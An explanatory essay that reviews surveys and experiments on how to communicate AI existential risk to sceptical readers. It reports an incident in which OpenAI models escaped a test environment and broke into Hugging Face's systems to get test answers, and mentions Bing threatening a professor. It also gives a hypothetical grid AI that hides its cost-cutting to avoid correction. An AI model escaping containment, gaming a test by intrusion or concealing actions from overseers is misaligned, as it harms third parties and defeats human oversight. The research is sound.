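The 27 per cent comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6 per cent of the voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters polled, left AI off their list.

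It is too strong to say that voters don't care, because they could choose only two issues, and someone who worries about rent and a sick parent may have no choices left. Many people also want something done. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Psychology may explain some of the gap between belief and action, but part of it depends on what the writer asks readers to do. Readers who already accept the danger need a specific request that is practical for them to agree to, and more evidence of the danger won't help them.

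Such readers may also be thinking of a different danger. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants saw 16 worries about AI in random order and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked 13th, ahead of only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems.

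Superintelligence's exact rank means little, because the differences between neighbouring items were small. But it was clearly below the top three, which all involve people using AI against other people. Quinnipiac's pollsters also found more worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans. Participants were still concerned about superintelligence, rating it above 2 ("somewhat concerned") on average. Gradually handing over control to AI ranked seventh and the concentration of power fifth, so arguments that don't depend on rogue agents may start closer to what people already fear.

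Half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other half also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence was almost a short argument. It was about an AI told to make as much money as possible, and explained that the AI would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But this is an average over all 16 worries, so the longer description of superintelligence could still have affected concern about superintelligence.

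### What AI experts doubt

Specialists gave different answers. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. To choose the objections, Field used a language model to extract common ones from 42 interviews with AI experts. In the survey, AGI meant AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The shares who agreed with the main sceptical statements were:

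- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated: 43 per cent.
- AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about: 42 per cent.
- Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives: 37 per cent.
- We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly: 35 per cent.
- Safety work often slows progress and wastes time: 17 per cent.

Yet 77 per cent of the experts said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least one in five must have agreed both with this and with the claim that the risks are overstated. These experts are not dismissing the argument but may object to the size of the probability, which an author can find out only by asking them for a number.

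The answers about tools, off switches and overstated risks tended to go together. Field describes two outlooks, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. A reader who thinks of AI as a tool has no reason to expect it to resist being switched off, which suggests that an explainer should defend the premise about agency before answering the question about the off switch.

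Many experts didn't know the terms used in arguments for AI risk. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The paper's summary gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

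Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The sample also included a few safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation). Clearer Thinking found no link between how much members of the public said they knew about AI and how concerned they were.

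None of the four texts in Field's small experiment had a significant effect. They were an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. If ignorance were the main problem, reading should have helped. A larger study might have found an effect, but this one gives an author no reason to assume that a sceptical expert just hasn't heard the argument.

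### Where critics and worriers part ways

*Why They Disagree* examines what public figures said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show, between 2018 and March 2026, whereas surveys offer people ready-made objections. The researchers used language models to summarise each guest's remarks about AI, break them into conclusions and premises, and label each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

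The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. For the 82 per cent of pairs that the models classed as incompatible, the researchers used them to identify the premises that clashed, and then to work out which clashes would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The clashes that didn't depend on any other are the "roots" of the disagreement.

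Claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the roots, forecasts 26 per cent, facts 19 per cent and value judgements only 11 per cent. Facts were a larger share of the premises, at 39 per cent. The guests mostly agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be bad, but they disagreed about what will happen next and why.

One example compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that developers can add safeguards at each step, and expects good AI systems to defeat any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements that stem from three questions: whether progress will be gradual enough for safety to keep up, whether good AI could make a failure recoverable, and whether the usual pattern of threats and countermeasures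 applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Another example of a chatbot misbehaving wouldn't settle any of these questions, because LeCun could agree that the chatbot misbehaved and still expect developers to fix it.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests the extraction was accurate, but it doesn't show whether the models identified the right disagreements. The guests are also a poor sample of ordinary readers. They differed little over values, while the most common objection in the 2023 survey was about which problems matter more.

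### A sceptical argument in premise form

Critics seldom number their premises, so *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does it for them. One of its reconstructions, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", develops a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
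2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and keeping or losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent AI from becoming an existential threat by making the right decisions.

This objection grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible and could have goals that conflict with ours, but disputes the claim that nobody will stop the AI. The philosophers reply that the later opportunities to stop it come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, obtain weapons by hacking and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Deciding not to build it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No leading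 AI company joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that employs one of the paper's seven authors.

The reply about later checkpoints will persuade only readers who already accept that such an AI would be powerful enough to prevail. Anyone who doubts this will see the reply as a list of things a superintelligence could do by definition. A simpler problem is that the conclusion is about what people *can* do, whereas the case for AI risk usually depends on what they *will* do. Many smokers, for example, don't quit even though they have the opportunity every day. The critics are still right that a short argument that includes the claim "we won't be able to stop it" should specify when this becomes true, because today people can.

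The paper's other two reconstructions don't deny any premise of the case. According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the CAIS statement, takes a similar position. It allows that recent progress may have made a rogue AI more likely to wipe out humanity, but denies that preventing this is a global priority, because other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so reducing these failings would deal with the risk without much work on takeover scenarios.

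The philosophers found little evidence that the debate about extinction distracts from other AI problems. Politicians kept passing laws about deepfakes and bias while that debate grew. Clearer Thinking's data support this, since people who worried more about one AI problem tended to worry more about all the others. But the philosophers concede some real trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased training data may do nothing about a rogue AI. They also object to the frailty argument, because careful researchers working separately could together create a danger none of them foresaw. If its defenders call that a human failing too, the argument becomes trivial, because every accident with technology would then count as one.

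### Matching doubts to support

The table pairs each of the six claims with a common doubt, and the last row is for people who accept all six. The podcast figures come from *Why They Disagree*. They count the guests who used each argument and don't measure how common it is among the public.

| Premise | Common doubt | Who holds it | Support that answers it | Where the doubt has merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
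| People will build AI with the necessary capabilities | It is far off or will never happen | 42% of surveyed experts thought AGI too distant to worry about; 10 podcast guests saw no near-term path to superintelligence | Dated examples of recent progress, and no higher threshold than the argument needs | Nobody knows the date, and success in one field doesn't prove ability in all of them |
| It will pursue goals | AI is a tool, or isn't conscious | 37% of surveyed experts; 8 podcast guests | Examples of AI agents at work, and an explanation that pursuing a goal doesn't require feelings | Useful agents may be only weakly goal-directed |
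| Its goals will conflict with people's | It does what its programmers say, or has no evolved urge to dominate | Many of the 8.8% who mentioned control in 2023; 5 podcast guests | An account of how training works, and reasons why an AI without such urges might still seek control | Some safety training works well, and, as Thorstad argues, different goals need not lead to a catastrophic pursuit of power |
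| It will be powerful enough to prevail | It has no body, or friendly AI will defeat it | 2 people in the 2023 survey; LeCun and 1 other podcast guest | A concrete account of how software could get money, helpers and machines | Intelligence is only one kind of power, and defenders will have AI too |
| Nobody will stop it | We can switch it off or decide not to build it | 35% of surveyed experts; 4 podcast guests | Reasons why the warning might come late and why competitors might not cooperate | People can still choose not to build it |
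| The outcome will be catastrophic | A future shared with machines, or left to them, could be good | 3 podcast guests | A plain statement of what people would lose, such as their lives | Whether to share power with AI is partly a question of values |
| None: the reader accepts the case | Other problems are more urgent | 36% of those who disagreed in 2023; a quarter of voters in 2026 left AI out of their top two issues despite thinking extinction likely | A specific, affordable request, and a reason to start early | Time and money are limited, and some safety measures do nothing about present harms |

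## Choosing between an argument, a story and a real incident

If a reader doubts the premise that people could lose control of an AI, a writer can give reasons why control might fail, tell a story in which it fails, or describe a real incident in which an AI got past its developers' controls. Few studies compare these formats, and the most direct comparison is a pilot with 100 participants.

### A story against three other texts

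In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly gave each participant one of four texts, with 25 people reading each. Participants then said whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulating AI. The answers ran from −1 ("less concerned") to 3 ("much more concerned"), with 0 for no change.

| Text | Average time | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
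|---|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| The views of experts | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| An argument that AI takes its goals literally and will seek power and resources to achieve them | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |

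The story did best on both questions, concern and regulation, but this may be due to chance. If all four texts had the same effect on concern, differences at least this large would still appear about 18 per cent of the time (p = 0.179). For regulation the figure is 40 per cent. The story also took the longest to read. The text about experts raised concern nearly as much in well under half the time, which matters to a writer who has only a minute of the reader's time.

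Wilson's study can't show that short texts make people more worried. He concludes that they clearly can, because 79 per cent of participants reported more concern, but the study had no control text, and participants judged their own change on a scale with three answers for a rise and only one for a fall. A fifth of them were his friends and family, some of whom had been hearing about AI risk from him for months. When AI Impacts compared people's estimates before and after reading, only 20 per cent rose.

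Wilson calls the effect on concern moderate, based on a Cohen's *f* of 0.228. Here *f* measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it would be zero if every text had alarmed readers equally. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about twice as many people as the study had.

The texts also mixed formats. The most successful one, the story, opens with three real incidents, including one in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a philosophy professor. Halfway through, two speakers debate whether a company should release a powerful new product, and one argues that a fall in reported incidents could mean that AI systems have become better at hiding problems.

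The argument from literal goals came last, though Wilson had found similar reasoning effective in conversation. When friends said that AI is just a machine with no desires, it often helped to explain briefly why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek resources. When others said that people always panic about new technology, he would reply that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humans survive, or that worldwide concern had helped to reduce the danger from nuclear technology. In conversation he could choose an argument that answered the person's doubt, whereas in the study 25 people read the same argument whatever they doubted. This could explain the poor result, although the sample is too small to be sure that the argument is really less effective than the others.

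### One-line messages about six dangers

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, ran a much larger test in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw a typical message three or four times.

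This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message 4 out of 5. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst.

Messages about jobs did best, and all three messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

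Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. That conclusion is stronger than their method supports, because the scores are relative. One of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them were persuasive, and the study didn't measure whether any message changed people's views or led them to act. The test compared topics using single lines, which are too short to include premises, so it doesn't show that a four-line argument about extinction would fail.

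Stories also did poorly. In one of the mental health messages, a speaker recalls that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked this line so much that without it, the average for the whole theme would have been about zero instead of negative. But one sentence is hardly a fair test of storytelling, because readers learn nothing about the speaker and don't see how the trouble developed.

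Stories about a single victim raised slightly more concern than statistics did in an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short text about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. One version of each text followed one victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the texts raised concern, but the stories raised it by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation more. Participants found the stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in an imagined future rather than drawn from news reports, so a story doesn't have to be true to hold people's attention.

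Seismic's researchers want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then turn public anger into support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. A reader who now fears for their job may also support a particular law without accepting any premise about AI taking control, so someone writing a case for AI risk would still have to argue for those premises.

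### Why people might turn away from talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to warnings about extinction:

- **Mortality avoidance.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold more tightly to what they already believe.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger after ten years, but most people's guesses are far too low. Scenarios in which AI improves faster and faster therefore feel unrealistic.
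- **The self-reference effect.** People remember and engage with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. Until recently, they could draw on many films about AI escaping control but no real cases.

Psychologists have studied all of these effects in other areas. The researchers acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential", because no experiment has shown that these effects cause people to ignore AI risk. Existential risk could have come last in the message test because of any of them, or because participants thought extinction was unlikely.

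The paper's other evidence fits self-reference and availability better than mortality avoidance. In August 2025, news that a 16-year-old had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot pushed searches for "AI suicide" far above the highest level "AI extinction" had ever reached. If people avoided reminders of death, they should have avoided this story too, but parents could easily imagine it happening in their own family.

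*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, raises the same difficulty. The researchers cite it as a success even though it is about mass death. They explain that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means that a message about mass death can work when people can connect it with something they already know, so mortality avoidance adds little to the explanation.

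The researchers' strongest claim is that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. An experiment at the University of Zurich counts against this. The university reports that texts about existential threats increased participants' fear of such scenarios, although participants remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The Zurich researchers concluded that people can take both kinds of danger seriously.

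A writer can use the self-reference explanation without accepting the rest, by starting with something readers know, such as software that nobody in their office fully understands, and then explaining how the danger grows from there.

### When a real incident replaced the experts

A real example became available in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that many people called the incident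 a "warning shot" and that its immediate consequences were limited.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups that tested messages about AI with conservative and liberal men and women. The first round was in late July and the second in mid-August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they hear it. Moderators can then ask them about the moments when their reactions changed.

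In the first round, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the later part of the script, about future catastrophes, as implausible scaremongering.

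Focus groups are too small to measure how common a reaction is, and the incident wasn't the only change to the script. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, and the script's admission may have made them less suspicious. Only a randomised test could show how much the incident contributed.

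The finding still suggests what was missing from the first script. Conservatives had heard that important people were worried but had no example of what worried them. A company head's warning is also easy to discount, since he may be advertising how powerful his product is. A break-in that his company has to apologise for is harder to dismiss as advertising.

Engagious recommends a script that starts with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes and finally specific government measures. It didn't compare this order with any other. Even in the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules competently. Campaigners who only want support for these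 measures may therefore not need to convince anyone of the extinction risk.

Polls since the incident show that the public is worried, but they can't establish that the incident is the cause. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October survey in which 8 in 10 people also wanted AI kept under human control. September's Quinnipiac University Poll found a high level of concern about human survival. This doesn't contradict Seismic's result from a year earlier, because the Quinnipiac respondents weren't choosing between messages.

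### Whether feeling closer to a danger changes policy views

Advocates of stories often assume that people will support action once a danger feels real to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on science funding and satellite security, two subjects unrelated to AI risk.

The As-If Machine is an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives. Participants gave some details about themselves and received an opening in which, for example, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts their evening. They continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject. Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Each group had about 300 people.

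The table gives the effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations, compared with each of the other groups.

| Subject | Closeness, against a ready-made story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy views, against a ready-made story | Policy views, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

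Personal stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views substantially for satellites and hardly at all for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because opinions about science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years, and people's politics better predicted their views on it. The stories also affected policy views more among people who knew little about science funding, and hardly at all among those who knew more.

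This explanation is reasonable but unproven. The two experiments differed in their policy questions and their ready-made stories. The science story was a hopeful account of a girl whose cancer was cured, while participants in the personal group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of funding cuts. Participants answered immediately after the task, so the experiments can't show whether the changes lasted.

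It's unclear which of the two subjects AI risk resembles. Most people have heard a lot about AI, but few will have a firm opinion on whether a government should test models before release. If settled opinions are the obstacle, a story may do more to win support for a specific, unfamiliar measure like this than to change people's general view of whether AI is good or bad.

Participants' comments about what went wrong are at least as useful to a writer as the averages. The 14-month wait was among the details people most often praised, because it made the problem concrete, and among those they most often rejected. Some thought nobody would wait that long for cancer treatment. Others believed the wait was real but not that funding cuts had caused it. Sceptics can reject a story about AI in the same way if it includes an exact date, a named weapon or a surprisingly foolish official.

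Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy, a problem that made up about one in eight of the substantive complaints in the first experiment. In the second experiment, some participants said their stories showed disruption without explaining how better security would have prevented it. A writer can avoid this by including the moment when a different decision would have changed the outcome, such as a manager ignoring a warning because no rule required the company to report it.

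### The case for each format

People who prefer numbered arguments want readers to be able to check the reasoning. They also want readers to see that, as Linch writes, they can reject any one scenario and still worry. But readers may agree with each line and still have no idea what the danger would look like.

Advocates of stories think that is why arguments fail. Ward's team recommends giving a danger a human face, and Ashkinaze and colleagues note that narratives can make imagined events resemble experience and reduce people's resistance to the message. Lower resistance is also a risk for readers, because someone absorbed in a story is less likely to ask whether its events would really follow from one another.

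A real incident is appealing because nobody can call it speculation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told Booth that if developers can't contain a model this capable, people should ask what to expect from much more powerful ones. But drawing conclusions about future models takes an argument beyond the incident itself. A sceptic can accept everything that happened at Hugging Face and still expect developers to learn from it.

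Incidents also have rival explanations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that such test environments are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. On this view, the incident mainly shows careless security. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that similar escapes had been happening for some time, and that nobody can fix every weakness a creative AI might find. Both accounts may be right, and careless companies are part of what worries people about AI.

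People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. This availability heuristic helps a writer who has a good example, but it can mislead readers. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", and acknowledge that people may overestimate how often such harm happens. An honest account of an incident should therefore say how unusual it was. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had so far found no other activity as severe, but had found a small number of cases in which its models got into accounts on other services.

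### Using the three together

Each format can do a different job in the same text. An incident supports a premise by showing that something of the kind has happened. A story illustrates a step that readers find hard to picture. The argument then shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on that story. Here is one way to combine them:

> Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and much of it will work with little supervision. Nobody knows how to make sure its goals are safe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into another company's systems to find the answers. They were only trying to pass the test, the damage was limited, and security staff stopped them. A more capable AI could be much harder to stop. For example, an AI running a city's power grid might cut costs in ways its managers would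 forbid if they knew. It would have a reason to hide what it was doing, and every year fewer engineers would remember how to run the grid without it. This exact story may never happen, but any AI with goals its developers didn't intend could have a reason to avoid correction, and people may come to depend on it before they notice those goals. If that happens with AI that is better than us at almost everything, we could lose control for good.

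The incident supports the claim that developers can't yet ensure safe behaviour. It gives only mixed support to the claim that people may be unable to stop an AI, because the AI escaped its isolation but security staff stopped it. The text includes both facts because, if it mentioned only the escape, a reader who looked up the rest might stop trusting the author.

The wording also keeps to what OpenAI disclosed. The company's evidence suggests that the models were fixated on a narrow task, although saying that they "wanted to be free" would make a better story. Engagious's outline says that the model engaged in deception, whereas OpenAI's July account describes cheating on a test. A writer would need a source to say that an AI lied to people. Like any evidence of goal pursuit, the incident doesn't establish that an AI would go as far as disempowering humanity.

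The power grid story shows how people could lose the ability to intervene even if there is no war or robot army. It assumes that the engineers forget how to do the work, which the argument then states in general terms as "people may come to depend on it". An author can check any draft for such assumptions by crossing out the story. If the conclusion no longer follows, the story contained a premise that the author needs to write down and defend. Crossing out the real incident tests the evidence in the same way. If this leaves a premise without support, the author is relying on a single case and should look for another.

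Nobody has tested a combination of argument, story and real incident against each one alone. Wilson's most successful text and Engagious's second script both mixed formats, which is mildly encouraging, but neither study can show that the mixture helped. A proper test would compare texts of the same length that support one premise with an argument, a story, an incident or all three.

Until someone runs that test, the reader's doubt is the best guide to which format should come first. Someone who says that AI risk is science fiction should hear about a real incident first. Someone who already believes that AI misbehaves, but can't see how that could lead to a permanent loss of control, needs a story about the steps in between. A critic who has already read many such stories will want the premises, and will probably be annoyed by another story.
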